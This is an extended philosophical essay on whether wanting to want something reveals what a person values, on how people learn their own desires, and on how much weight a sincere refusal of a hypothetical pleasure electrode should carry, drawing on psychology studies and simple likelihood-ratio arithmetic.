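Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, discusses a later essay on identification and wholeheartedness in which Frankfurt admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". Frankfurt still denied that it had to be arbitrary for a person to stop examining his desires, and he compared this to checking arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures can always check the total again, but she may reasonably stop when her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one next time.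 In the same way, a person may stop examining his desires when he finds no conflict among them and expects none.

This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. A reasonable person does stop checking somewhere, and Watson would have to say why desires are different. But the comparison creates a difficulty for the defining claim. A sum has a correct total whether or not anyone checks it, and a bookkeeper who misreads the same figure every time will get the same wrong total every time. Getting the same total repeatedly is only evidence that it is right. If values are like totals, a person's settled second-order volition is also only evidence of them and could be mistaken. If instead the person's decision makes something a value, there is no correct answer to find, and the purpose of checking is unclear.

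In 1992 Frankfurt changed his account again, saying that a person identifies with a desire when he is satisfied with it. He defined satisfaction as the absence of any tendency to alter one's condition. This ends the series of higher-order desires, since being satisfied doesn't require a further desire to be satisfied. Peeters objects that it conflicts with Frankfurt's picture of a person as someone who actively takes a stand. The definition is also too broad. A man may have no tendency to change his desires because he approves of them, because he is exhausted, or because he has never thought about them. His satisfaction tells us much about what he values only in the first case.

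People who side with one of their desires against another may be wrong about themselves. Frankfurt describes a man who wants to compliment an acquaintance on a recent success but also notices a jealous desire to hurt him. According to Frankfurt, the man makes the jealous desire external to himself by siding with the other one. Peeters replies that the jealous desire is still the man's own, and that he may have taken sides only because he wants to seem decent to himself and others. Peeters draws on the philosopher David Velleman, who thinks that people who identify with some of their motives are often mistaking an ideal of themselves for who they really are.

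Peeters goes too far in concluding that anyone who identifies with a desire in this way is deceiving himself. The man can know that the jealousy is his and still want to be rid of it. But the suspicion is fair in some cases, including Joan's. If she thinks of herself as a devoted nurse, she may disown any attraction to the electrode because a devoted nurse wouldn't feel it.

### Judging that something is worth doing

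Watson thinks Frankfurt has the order of events wrong. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, rather than choosing among their desires. Sometimes they settle on something they had no desire to do until then. Once they have judged that it is worth doing, they also want their desire to do it to prevail, for the same reasons. This second-order volition comes after the judgement and gets its importance from it.

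For Watson, to value something is to think it good, and a person's values are the principles and ends that they would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as making for a good and defensible life. A person can desire something without valuing it at all. He gives the example of a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees no reason at all to drown the child, rather than a reason that is outweighed by others.

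He also contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that celibacy will make his life most fulfilling, but he thinks sex has value and knows he is giving something up. The other believes that his sexual feelings are the work of the devil and thinks he loses nothing by resisting them. Both men act the same way, and both might wish to be free of sexual desire.

Joan could resemble either of them. She may think that the bliss would be worth having but that her friends are worth more, or she may think that bliss from an electrode is worth nothing. Either way, she would refuse the surgeon, and she might say that she doesn't want to become someone who wants only the current. We can't tell from that whether she values pleasure. To find out, the surgeon could ask whether she feels that she is giving anything up.

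Watson's account also explains why people sometimes care about having a desire for reasons beyond its consequences. Suppose that tasteless capsules supplied all our food and we never felt hungry again. Many people would find this depressing, even though the capsules nourished them well, because they value having an appetite and satisfying it. Joan may likewise value missing her friends when she hasn't seen them for a month. If she does, seeing them on Sundays is not her only reason for wanting to go on caring about them.

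Watson's account has weaknesses too. He admits that it is hard to say in an informative way what valuing is, and that the idea of people with coherent plans for a good life is "something of a fiction". The three-year-old who grieves for her dog couldn't state any principles, so his account implies that she has no values, as Frankfurt's would. He also points out that a strong desire can temporarily influence a person's judgement, so that she thinks a thing worthwhile only while she wants it. Fear can presumably do the same. If the thought of brain surgery terrifies Joan, she may say something in the consulting room that she wouldn't say when calm.

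### Being attracted to something

Judgement may seem too detached from feeling to be the basis for what matters to a person. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, focuses instead on attraction. He defends the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires. Some philosophers who hold this view count only second-order desires. Heathwood counts desires of both orders, but only if the person is genuinely attracted to what she desires.

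Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man who has been working indoors all morning badly wants to walk in the country. Then he gets a note from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed and relies on his company, and he visits the acquaintance with a sinking heart. In one sense he must have wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk, since he freely chose the visit. In another sense he didn't want to visit at all. Heathwood calls the first kind of wanting behavioural, because it is a disposition to act. The second kind involves finding the thing appealing and looking forward to it with some enthusiasm.

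Behavioural desires can be strange. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, although nothing about a playing radio appeals to him. Derek Parfit imagined someone injecting you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with a powerful desire for another dose. The desire isn't unpleasant, the dose gives no pleasure, and you will always have plenty of the drug. Over time, you have thousands of extra desires, all satisfied, but it is hard to see how this has done you any good. Heathwood would explain this by saying that you never find the drug attractive. The defining claim suggests another explanation, which is that you don't want to want it.

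The two explanations have different implications in Heathwood's case of a smoker who quits. For a month the man craves cigarettes almost constantly, but he resists because he most wants not to smoke. Presumably he also wants to act on that desire, and every day he does. He would say that the month was terrible and that he never wants to repeat it, yet it would have been a splendid month if having the will one wants were enough to make life go well. His wish to quit was sensible, but he felt no enthusiasm for it, and satisfying it did little for him at the time.

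Attraction therefore seems a better guide than second-order desire to how well someone's life is going, but it is a worse guide to what a person values. Heathwood describes two friends who both long for the last slice of pizza. One lets the other have it, and he keeps wanting the slice all evening but doesn't regret what he did. Heathwood concludes that the man acted against his own interest, which seems right. But his friend's enjoyment, or being a generous person, must be among the things the man values, however little it appealed to him at the time. The same is true of Gosling's reluctant visitor, who gave up his walk because another man's suffering mattered to him.

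Heathwood offers his theory only as an account of well-being, so these cases don't count against it. But they show that Joan could be strongly attracted to the current, and even be better off with it, while valuing her patients more. Even if a surgeon showed that the electrode would be good for her, that wouldn't show she was wrong to refuse it.

### When the wish is the mistake

A woman who is addicted to heroin hates wanting it, and she goes to a clinic to get rid of the craving. A man who grew up in a strict church is attracted to a male friend, is disgusted by the attraction, and desperately wishes he didn't feel it. Both want to lose a desire and not to be moved by it. Yet many people would say that the woman's wish expresses what she really cares about, while the man's was imposed on him by his upbringing. If to value something is to want to want it, the two cases must be treated alike,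 and the man no more values loving a man than the woman values heroin.

Both the man's wish and the woman's depend on beliefs. He wants to do what is right and believes it would be wrong to love another man. If he gave up that belief, the wish would probably disappear and the attraction would remain. Her wish depends on beliefs such as that heroin will ruin her health and make her lose her job. If a new drug gave her the same high with none of the damage, she might not mind craving it. The difference between them may well be that her beliefs are true and his is false, but nobody could discover that by examining their second-order preferences, which have the same form.

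Watson can explain some cases of this kind. He points out that people may keep an aversion they were brought up with long after they stop agreeing with it. For instance, a woman may recoil from divorce although she no longer sees any reason to stay married. If the man's disgust is like that, it isn't one of his values. But if he sincerely defends his church's teaching when he is calm, Watson's account implies that he values abstaining. This is perhaps less odd than it sounds, because he may value both obeying God and his friend's love, and have no way to honour both. Still, it seems wrong to go further and say that the love doesn't matter to him because he wishes it would go away.

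Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is an example of the same conflict. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has learned to think of helping a runaway as stealing, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask him about the man on his raft, he can't do it, and he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong and blames his own weakness. If he wishes he had been firmer, he has a second-order volition against the kindness that moved him. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder think that Huck's concern for Jim is deep in his character and that he deserves praise for acting on it, even though he blames himself.

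Most modern readers agree with them, but perhaps simply because people tend to see whatever they think is morally good in someone as part of that person's "true self". In 2014 the psychologists George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published experiments in which people read about someone's behaviour and judged whether it reflected that person's true self. They were more likely to say it did when they thought the behaviour was morally good, so people with different moral views disagreed about which behaviour reflected the true self. The pattern held whether the behaviour came from the person's beliefs or feelings. Julian De Freitas and colleagues later found the same tendency in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity.

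These results weaken the examples on both sides. Readers who approve of kindness and disapprove of slavery will tend to see the real Huck in his kindness, so their impression is poor evidence of how Huck's mind works. But the defining claim gets much of its support from the addict who hates his craving, and most readers disapprove of addiction too. Perhaps they see his real self in his wish to abstain because they think he ought to abstain. Likewise, someone who considers friendship nobler than pleasure will find it obvious that Joan's refusal comes from the real Joan. However, the experiments measured what observers believe about other people, and those beliefs could sometimes be right. Huck protected Jim at some risk to himself, and that is a reason for people of any moral view to think he cared about Jim.

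### What a second-order preference is evidence of

The doctor, the grieving child and the man from the strict church are problems for the defining claim, and Frankfurt's replies don't solve them. The evidential claim is much easier to defend, and Watson's argument even supports it. If people usually want a desire to prevail because they have judged something worth doing, the second-order volition is an effect of that judgement and can be evidence of it, as a fever can be evidence of an infection. The volition doesn't need any special authority to be evidence, so the regress doesn't arise.

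But a person's wish to have or lose a desire can be better evidence of what else he has at stake than of whether he values the thing desired. The churchgoer's wish to lose his attraction is a strong sign that he cares about being good, or about keeping his family and his faith. It is a weak sign that loving a man would mean nothing to him, because he would probably be less desperate if that were true. Similarly, the doctor's wish to crave a drug is better evidence that he cares about his patients than that he values the drug.

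Joan's wish not to become someone who wants only the current is therefore evidence that she values her friends, her patients or something else the electrode would take from her. It is much weaker evidence that the bliss would be worthless to her, because she could have the same wish if she thought the bliss was a great good and her friends were a greater one.

If she has the wish only because she wants to keep her friends, it adds little to her refusal, which she has already explained by mentioning them. It would add more if she told the surgeon that she longed for the current. Her wish to be rid of that longing might then be his only evidence that something else mattered to her.

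## How people come to believe they have a desire, and how often they are wrong

Suppose Joan does tell the surgeon that she longs for the current and wishes she didn't. He hears only her words, and to learn anything from them he has to trust that she formed a correct belief about what she wants and then expressed it accurately. She could have gone wrong at either step.

### From the desire to the words

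A person can have a desire without believing that she has it. She hears that a colleague is leaving, feels a rush of joy, and only then realises that she wanted him gone. People can also believe in a desire that isn't there, like a man who has told his friends for ten years that he wants to learn the piano but has never tried to play. Or they may be right that they want something but wrong about how much they want it, or about what exactly it is.

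Even someone who knows what she wants may not say so. Joan, for example, may hide her longing because she is ashamed of it. To find out how often people answer untruthfully, psychologists sometimes connect them to a machine and falsely tell them that it detects lies. Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed two decades of these studies in 1993 and found that people generally gave less flattering answers when connected to the machine. They can't have learned anything about themselves from being connected to it, so people probably hold something back when they aren't.

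The surgeon learns of Joan's wish to be rid of her longing by the same two steps, so she could be wrong about having the wish. Even if she does have it, she could be wrong about the longing. For example, a woman whose parents always called her greedy may sincerely wish to be less greedy, even though she is no greedier than anyone else.

How often we should expect people to be wrong about their desires depends on how they find out what they want. Philosophers have three main accounts of this, and each predicts different errors.

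### Looking inwards

John Locke thought that people perceive the workings of their own minds much as they perceive things around them. Modern versions of this view, such as David Armstrong's, describe an inner sense, a mechanism in the brain that scans for mental states and produces beliefs about them. If Joan longs for the current, the scanner detects the longing and she comes to believe she has it.

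A scanner might miss faint desires or confuse two similar ones. The philosopher Lauren Ashwell, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), points out that it might even detect no desires at all. She sees this as a weakness of the account, because philosophers usually want to explain why people know their own minds better than they know anyone else's. But she also doubts that people know their desires as securely as philosophers tend to assume, and if she is right, perhaps we should expect the scanner to be unreliable.

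The philosopher Alex Byrne makes a different objection in *Knowing What I Want*. If people used a special scanner to detect some of their mental states and ordinary reasoning to work out others, an injury could presumably break the scanner and leave the reasoning intact. The patient would then have to infer from scratching her shin that she probably had an itch. Byrne thinks this never happens, which suggests to him that people use the same general ability to learn about all their mental states. The argument is reasonable but weak, since doctors might have overlooked a rare injury, or the scanner might share so much of the brain with other abilities that it never fails alone.

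It is also unclear what the scanner would detect. If a desire is a readiness to act, it is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, and nobody can see that a glass is fragile just by looking at it. *A puzzle about desire* develops this point by showing that three claims cannot all be true: all desires are dispositions, people have especially secure knowledge of some of their desires, and people have no such knowledge of any disposition. The paper rejects the first claim, on the grounds that some desires are things we feel.

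If other desires are dispositions that people don't feel, Joan could want the current without noticing any pull towards it.

### Looking at the thing itself

If someone asks you whether you think there will be a third world war, you probably think about armies and alliances rather than search your mind for a belief. Gareth Evans made this observation, and philosophers now call the method transparent, because you answer a question about your own mind by looking through it at the world.

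The method works very well for beliefs. Byrne puts it as a rule: if something is the case, believe that you believe it. If you think it is raining and conclude that you believe it is raining, you are right about your belief even if it is dry outside, because you had to hold that belief to apply the rule.

Byrne extends the method to desires. Asked whether he wants to go to the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street, he thinks about the food, the décor and the journey. He settles on this rule: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. "Desirable" here means pleasant, excellent and so on. The rule doesn't use "best" because he may think the Indian restaurant is best and also want to go to the sushi bar. Or the Indian restaurant may be best only because a boring companion, who could publish Byrne's poetry, would take offence if he stayed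 at home, in which case he goes without wanting to.

Following this rule can produce a false belief. Byrne imagines lying miserable on the sofa. He knows that a bike ride by the river would be lovely and would cheer him up, but he doesn't want to go. He defends the rule by arguing that such cases are unusual, since people mostly want what they think desirable. He adds that the man on the sofa isn't misled. The man knows that he intends to stay, and he thinks that staying is neither desirable nor better overall than cycling. Since nothing would stop him from going if he wanted to, he concludes that he doesn't want to.

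Ashwell objects that a man on a comfortable sofa can think that both lying there and going out would be desirable, know that he doesn't want to go out, and still have no reason under Byrne's rule not to conclude that he does. She also thinks that Byrne sometimes has the order wrong. When staying has nothing to recommend it, the man may decide to stay because he has noticed that he doesn't want to go.

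A natural repair is to say that people learn what they want from what looks desirable to them, rather than from what they judge to be desirable. Your dentist can convince you that flossing is worthwhile without making it look attractive. Ashwell considers this repair in an earlier conference paper, *Knowing Our Desires*, but finds that it doesn't fully work. Something may look delightful to a person who feels no motivation to get it, especially if wanting and liking depend on different brain systems, as Berridge argues. She also cites research showing that children already talk about different people wanting different things at about two and a half, although they don't usually contrast their own beliefs with other people's until after the age of three. If children learned what they wanted by seeing which things looked desirable, as though desirability were a property like colour, we would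 expect them to assume that everyone wanted the same things.

Ashwell concludes that to know what they want, people have to pay some attention to themselves as well as to the thing they might want. They notice a pull towards the wine, for example, or that they have started to reach for the bottle. This seems right, but people don't always notice these signs, and then they may judge what they want by what they think is good for them. Ashwell's example is the heroine of a romantic comedy who spends most of the film denying that she wants the man she ends up with. She asks herself whether it would be good to be with him, decides that he is infuriating and that her family would disapprove, and wrongly concludes that she doesn't want him.

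Joan could make the same mistake. She thinks about a life spent in a clinic bed, judges that it would be a waste, and reports that she has no desire for it. If she does feel some desire for the current, her report is false, but the surgeon can still learn something from it about her judgement. On Watson's view, people's values are what they judge to be good, so the false report would be fairly good evidence of her values. The same goes for her wish not to become someone who wants only the current, if she reached it by asking whether that would be a good sort of person to be.

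### Working it out from clues

Some desires are harder to discover than a desire for sushi. *Knowing What One Wants* (Lawlor, 2009) describes a woman named Katherine who is watching her small son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. The words surprise her, and she begins to wonder whether she wants a second child.

Over the following weeks, Katherine notices herself lingering over the memory of holding a newborn as she puts away clothes her son has outgrown. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something like envy. She tries saying to herself that she wants another child, to see whether she resists the idea. She may also notice that every child she imagines is exactly like the one she has, and decide that what she really wants is to have him all over again.

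According to Lawlor, Katherine is looking for the cause of her thoughts and feelings. She asks why she keeps thinking about babies, and a desire for a child would explain it. If that is the right answer, what she imagines will often change. She stops asking whether she wants a child and starts asking how having one would work, and she feels hope or excitement instead of wistfulness.

These signs can mislead her. As Lawlor points out, some people find it so uncomfortable not to know what they want that they seize on the first answer and try to live by it. They feel relieved, but only because they have stopped wondering. Others can always think of another desire that would explain the same feelings, so they never settle on one. The signs may also have nothing to do with desire. A new father may keep picturing himself dropping his baby because he is terrified of doing it, and he would be badly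 mistaken to conclude that he wants to.

Lawlor claims only that people often learn about their desires in this way, and she accepts that they may know some desires, such as thirst, without having to work them out. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, goes much further. He argues that people learn about their own beliefs and desires by turning on themselves the ability they use to understand others. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *The Opacity of Mind*, explains that he follows Gilbert Ryle, who thought that people find out about themselves in principle the same way they find out about anyone else. They do have more evidence about themselves, such as Joan's inner speech and the feeling of her stomach turning, which the surgeon can't observe.

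If Carruthers is right, people should make mistakes whenever the clues mislead them, and those mistakes should usually be plausible. Michael Gazzaniga found an example in his work with patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated to treat epilepsy. He showed the word "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, which could understand the word but could not produce speech. The man got up and began to leave. When Gazzaniga asked where he was going, the man, whose speech was controlled by his left hemisphere, which had not seen the word, said he was going to get a Coke. He had apparently noticed that he was standing up and made up a desire to explain it, but he gave no sign of guessing.

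Few people have had this operation, so Carruthers also needs evidence from ordinary people. Peters (2017) describes how Carruthers uses studies in which posture and head movements affected the attitudes people reported. In one of these, Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty asked students to nod or shake their heads while listening to an editorial, supposedly to test the headphones. The students who nodded agreed with the editorial more than the others did when its arguments were strong, and less when they were weak. Briñol and Petty argue that nodding made the students more confident in whatever they were already thinking. If so, the nodding may have changed their attitudes, and they may have reported those attitudes accurately.

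### Inventing reasons

Gazzaniga's patient explained his behaviour by inventing a desire. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that healthy people invent explanations all the time. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have made a difference when asked about it directly.

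In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. Their 120 volunteers looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked the volunteer to explain the choice. But on three trials he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. The volunteers noticed the switch at the time on only about 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even counting those who later claimed to have suspected something. Many gave reasons for preferring the woman they had rejected, and some could only have come from the wrong photograph. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

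The team called this effect "choice blindness" and found it again outside the laboratory. In 2010 they asked 180 supermarket shoppers to compare two jams or two teas, then secretly switched them before offering a second taste or smell. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. In 2012 the team altered people's answers to a survey on moral questions, so that someone who had agreed with a statement appeared to have agreed with its opposite. Of 160 people, 69% accepted at least one of two reversed answers, and many argued for it.

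These mistakes can also affect later preferences. When Johansson and colleagues asked volunteers in 2014 to choose between the same faces a second time, the volunteers tended to pick the ones they had been tricked into thinking they had chosen before. This looks like a small case of a view of the philosopher Charles Taylor's, discussed by Lawlor, that people partly shape their feelings by interpreting them, since falsely believing they had preferred a face helped lead the volunteers to prefer it.

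### What the inventions don't show

Someone who trusts people's reports can answer that the shoppers knew which stockings they preferred but were wrong about why. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who defend a form of inner sense, draw this distinction between detecting a mental state and working out what caused it. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson thought people had no direct access to the processes behind their judgements, but allowed that a person generally knows more than an observer about his own emotions, evaluations and plans.

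This is a good reply to the stockings study, which was about judgements of quality anyway. It is a less complete reply to choice blindness, because the volunteers seemed to misreport the preference itself. But that preference was weak. They had formed it a few seconds earlier, between photographs of two strangers whom the experimenters had chosen to be roughly equal in attractiveness, and it had no consequences for them. They may have forgotten which photograph they had pointed to and trusted the experimenter. It would be much harder to mislead people about a choice that mattered to them, such as whom they married.

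Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found in 2013 that people usually notice when their choice has been switched if they are first questioned carefully about it. They repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices, before the volunteers saw the switched photograph, a trained interviewer helped them describe in detail how they had decided. The volunteers then noticed the switch 80% of the time. Perhaps the interview helped them see how they had really made the choice, as Petitmengin believes, or perhaps it just fixed the face in their memory.

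Joan has presumably thought about her friends far more than the volunteers thought about the photographs, so nobody is likely to trick her into believing that she accepted the electrode. But the surgeon should be more careful with her explanation of why she refused it. If she says she refused because of her friends, she could be mistaken, as the shoppers were. She might really have refused because brain surgery frightened her, and then found a reason that made sense.

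### How well people's reports predict other things

None of these experiments measures how often people are wrong about their desires in ordinary life. To find that out, a researcher would need to know what people want without asking them, and nobody can observe a desire directly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a woman who wants tea tends to make some, find the thought of it pleasant, and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies is the desire and which are only its effects. Researchers therefore choose something they can measure and see how closely it matches what people say. They usually express the match as a correlation, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

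The highest figures come from studies of what people intend to do. In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier reviews, covering 422 studies and about 82,000 people, and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour. That is high for psychology, but it means differences in people's intentions accounted for only 28% of the variation in their behaviour.

Sheeran also closely examined some studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. Typically 47% of the people who intended to act failed to do so, while only 7% of those who did not intend to act did it anyway. A 2023 review by Katharina Feil and colleagues, covering almost 30,000 people, also found that nearly half of those who intended to exercise did not follow through.

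The people who didn't intend to go to the gym had an easy time keeping their word, because skipping it takes no effort. Their record therefore doesn't show that people are generally more reliable when they say no than when they say yes. Someone who intends not to smoke has a much harder time. Refusing an electrode is more like skipping the gym, at least for someone who has never felt the current.

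Failing to act also doesn't prove that someone had no real intention or desire to act. A woman who didn't exercise all week may have wanted to, but had to stay home with a sick child or wanted sleep more. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions, for instance by warning them about a risk, to see whether their behaviour changed too. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36. So intentions do influence what people do, but a good deal less than one might expect from asking people what they intend.

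Reports of broader motives fare much worse. Psychologists have long measured these motives by showing people ambiguous pictures, such as two women in a laboratory, and asking them to make up stories. Trained readers then count how often the stories mention doing something well, being close to others, or having influence over them. In 2014 Martin Köllner and Oliver Schultheiss combined 56 samples totaling 6,151 people and compared the stories with questionnaires about the same motives. The average correlation was 0.13. It was about 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for closeness, and 0.04 for power, which is too low to distinguish from zero.

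The stories measure what a picture brings to mind, which may not be what a person wants. She may think of power because she wants it, because she fears it, or because she has just watched a film about a king. If the stories do reveal what people want, most people have very little idea of what that is.

Romantic preferences are somewhere in between, although the comparison is harder to interpret. In a study published in 2025, Paul Eastwick and colleagues asked 10,358 people in 43 countries how much they wanted an ideal partner to have each of 35 qualities, such as intelligence or a sense of humour. Participants also rated how far a real person had these qualities and how they felt about that person. Those in relationships rated their partner, and single people rated someone they would like to be with.

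The researchers then asked whether people felt more positive about someone who matched their own ideals. Almost everyone prefers a kind partner to a cruel one, so the researchers corrected for qualities that are popular in general. After that correction, the effect of matching was 0.19, which can be read much like a correlation, and a further correction for general preferences lowered it to 0.11. For single qualities, the effect averaged only 0.04. A man who says he cares unusually strongly about intelligence is therefore barely more likely than other men to prefer the person he considers intelligent.

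Both men and women also underestimated how much attractiveness mattered to them, women especially. Women overestimated how much they cared about a partner's earning potential, and men underestimated it. These findings depend on inferring how much a quality matters from how strongly it goes with warm feelings. That inference isn't entirely safe, since people may find someone attractive because they love them. The feelings are also self-reported, so the study compares what people say they want in general with what they say about a particular person.

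### Allowing for poor measures

Low correlations can also come from bad measurement. If a bathroom scale gave a slightly different weight every time you stepped on it, its readings would correlate poorly with your real weight, even if your weight stayed the same. Psychologists estimate a measure's reliability from 0 to 1, for example by testing the same people twice. To estimate what the correlation between two measures would be if both were perfect, they divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

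Suppose the measures of intention and behaviour each have a reliability of 0.8. The correction then raises Sheeran's correlation of 0.53 to about 0.66, so measurement error accounts for part of the apparent gap between what people intend and what they do. Picture stories are probably less reliable. If their reliability is 0.6 and that of the questionnaires is 0.8, Köllner and Schultheiss's correlation of 0.13 rises only to 0.19. With figures like these, poor measurement cannot explain why the stories and the questionnaires correlate so weakly.

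The psychologist David McClelland thought questionnaires and stories give different results because they measure two kinds of motive. In 1989, he, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued that questionnaires better predict what people choose when they stop to think, while the stories people write better predict what they keep doing over the years without being asked. A woman who denies any interest in power but writes stories about generals might then be right about the goals she sets herself, and still tend to take charge of the committees she joins. If Joan's answers to the surgeon are like answers to a questionnaire, they may predict quite well whether she would sign the consent form, but much less well what she would do in a room with the switch.

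## How much a sincere refusal should count

Joan has just told her surgeon no, and he now knows that people are sometimes wrong about what they want. He should treat her answer as evidence but not as proof, and its weight depends on its likelihood ratio. Two people who argued about this on an internet forum in 2011 raised most of the relevant considerations, although neither used numbers.

### Beliefs about desires, or indigestion

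In the June 2011 LessWrong post *Why No Wireheading?*, a contributor called muflax asked other readers for a reason why wireheading would be bad. The device muflax imagined would stimulate the whole reward system, so it would produce every enjoyable feeling, including the feeling of having got what one wanted.

muflax compared people who claim to value something beyond reward to people who claim to feel the presence of the Holy Ghost. They draw a very specific conclusion from an odd feeling that might only be indigestion. According to the post, people simply predict which actions will feel rewarding and then do them. If muflax got something he wanted and it didn't feel rewarding, he would blame a bad prediction. This makes the view hard to test, because a man who spends years on a project that never makes him happy would only count as having predicted badly.

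One commenter replied with an imaginary machine that makes paper clips. It predicts how many paper clips each possible action would produce and picks the action with the highest number. It could alter its own memory so that it believed there were trillions of paper clips, but it would reject this option because it predicts that doing so would produce hardly any real ones. So a mind can care about the world and not just about its own picture of it. But muflax answered that a cruder machine, built like a thermostat, would change its own reading, and saw no evidence that humans are any different.

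The astonished commenter wrote, "My beliefs about my desires are surely correlated with my desires," and added that most of humanity also said they didn't want to be wireheaded. The commenter asked whether all these people were so inaccurate that they weren't even slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

In reply, muflax denied that most of humanity opposes wireheading and suggested other explanations for the people who do. They might be wrong about their own minds, or they might be signalling, which means saying something for the impression it makes, perhaps without realising it. Psychologists already know that people do both. muflax also appealed to a prior, which is how probable a claim is before we consider the new evidence. Human brains learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever brought a reward, and muflax thought such a mind should always choose wireheading if it can, so the refusals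 need explaining.

The commenter took this to mean that a hidden part of the mind wants the electrode while the conscious part refuses it. But muflax was thinking of something more like Gazzaniga's patient, who found himself walking and made up a reason. On this view, the conscious mind notices impulses whose origin it doesn't know and invents a story to explain them.

Even so, muflax called the disagreement a major reason for not simply endorsing wireheading. That only makes sense if the refusals are some evidence, as the commenter rightly insisted. If people's beliefs about their desires correlate with their desires at all, a refusal makes it at least slightly more likely that the person doesn't want the electrode.

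The commenter cited the correlation between desires and reports to defend what people say about themselves, but a sceptic can accept the correlation and reply that it may be too weak to make the reports reliable. A weather forecaster who is right on 51 days out of 100 is more likely to be right than wrong, but her forecasts are too unreliable to plan around.

### What a correlation is worth

Suppose half of people would really prefer the current to their present lives and half would rather keep their lives, and that when a surgeon asks them, half accept and half refuse. Trafimow (2015), in *The intelligibility of r or r^2 as an effect size statistic*, explains that in this simple case, a correlation of r between preference and answer means that the two match in a proportion 0.5 + r/2 of cases. With a correlation of 0.3, 65% of people give the answer that matches their preference.

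Among people who prefer their lives, 65% refuse the electrode, while 35% of those who prefer the current mistakenly refuse it too. A refusal is therefore about 1.9 times (65/35) as likely from someone who prefers her life as from someone who prefers the current. In general, the likelihood ratio is (1 + r)/(1 − r).

To use this figure, the surgeon turns his prior into odds, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, and turns the result back into a probability. If he first thought there was a 10% chance that Joan preferred her life, his odds were 1 to 9. A refusal with a likelihood ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

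| Correlation | Likelihood ratio of a refusal | Probability, starting from 50% | Probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 65% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 25% |

The correlation between what people intend and what they do is about 0.5. If people's reports matched their desires that closely, a surgeon who started at 10% should still think, after hearing Joan's answer, that she would probably rather have the current. The correlation between questionnaires and picture stories is about 0.1, and at that level, her answer would hardly matter. Neither figure measures how well people's reports match their desires, so both are only rough guides. If people could never be wrong about what they want, as Sotala argued in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, the correlation would be 1 and a sincere refusal would settle what Joan wants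 now.

Weak correlations can still be useful. Rosenthal and Rubin (1982), in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*, proposed showing a correlation as a difference between two success rates. Psychotherapy, for instance, has a correlation of about 0.32 with getting better. In their display, this is equivalent to raising the success rate from 34% to 66%, even though therapy accounts for only 10% (0.32 squared) of the variation in how patients do.

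### When one answer is much more common

Statisticians disagree about how far the simple formula applies when people don't split evenly. Trafimow suggests that it works tolerably well if the split is fairly even but not if it is very uneven. The psychologists McGrath and Meyer likewise warn that how common something is can change how large an effect a correlation seems to show.

This matters for Joan because most people may refuse. Suppose that 100 of 200 people prefer their lives and the other 100 prefer the current, but 180 refuse. If the correlation is still 0.3, then 99 of those who prefer their lives refuse, and so do 81 of those who prefer the current. The likelihood ratio of a refusal falls from 1.9 to 1.2. Of the 20 people who accept, 19 prefer the current, so a patient's acceptance would be much stronger evidence of his preference than Joan's refusal is of hers.

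An extreme sceptic can consistently hold fewer positions than the table suggests. Suppose he thinks that only 10 people in 100 prefer their lives, although 90 in 100 refuse. Then at least 80 of the refusals must come from people who would rather have the current. The likelihood ratio of a refusal can't be higher than about 1.1, and the correlation between refusals and preferences can't be higher than about 0.11. If he grants that people's reports have a correlation of 0.3 with their preferences, he has to give up either the 10 or the 90.

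But the correlation can be low even when nearly every report is true. Almost nobody wants to drink bleach, and almost everybody says they don't. If the few who do want to drink it deny it, the correlation will be about zero. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want to drink bleach, mostly because so few people do and only slightly because he says he doesn't.

If muflax is right, wireheading is the reverse of this, because everybody values only reward and anyone who says otherwise is mistaken. Joan's answer alone is only weak evidence against a claim about everybody, so the commenter also appealed to the number of people who agree with her.

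### When nearly everyone agrees

If a hundred people each gave a refusal with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and their errors were independent, we could multiply the ratios to get a combined ratio of more than 80 million. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a similar result about juries in 1785. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger jury, and almost certain to be right in a large enough one.

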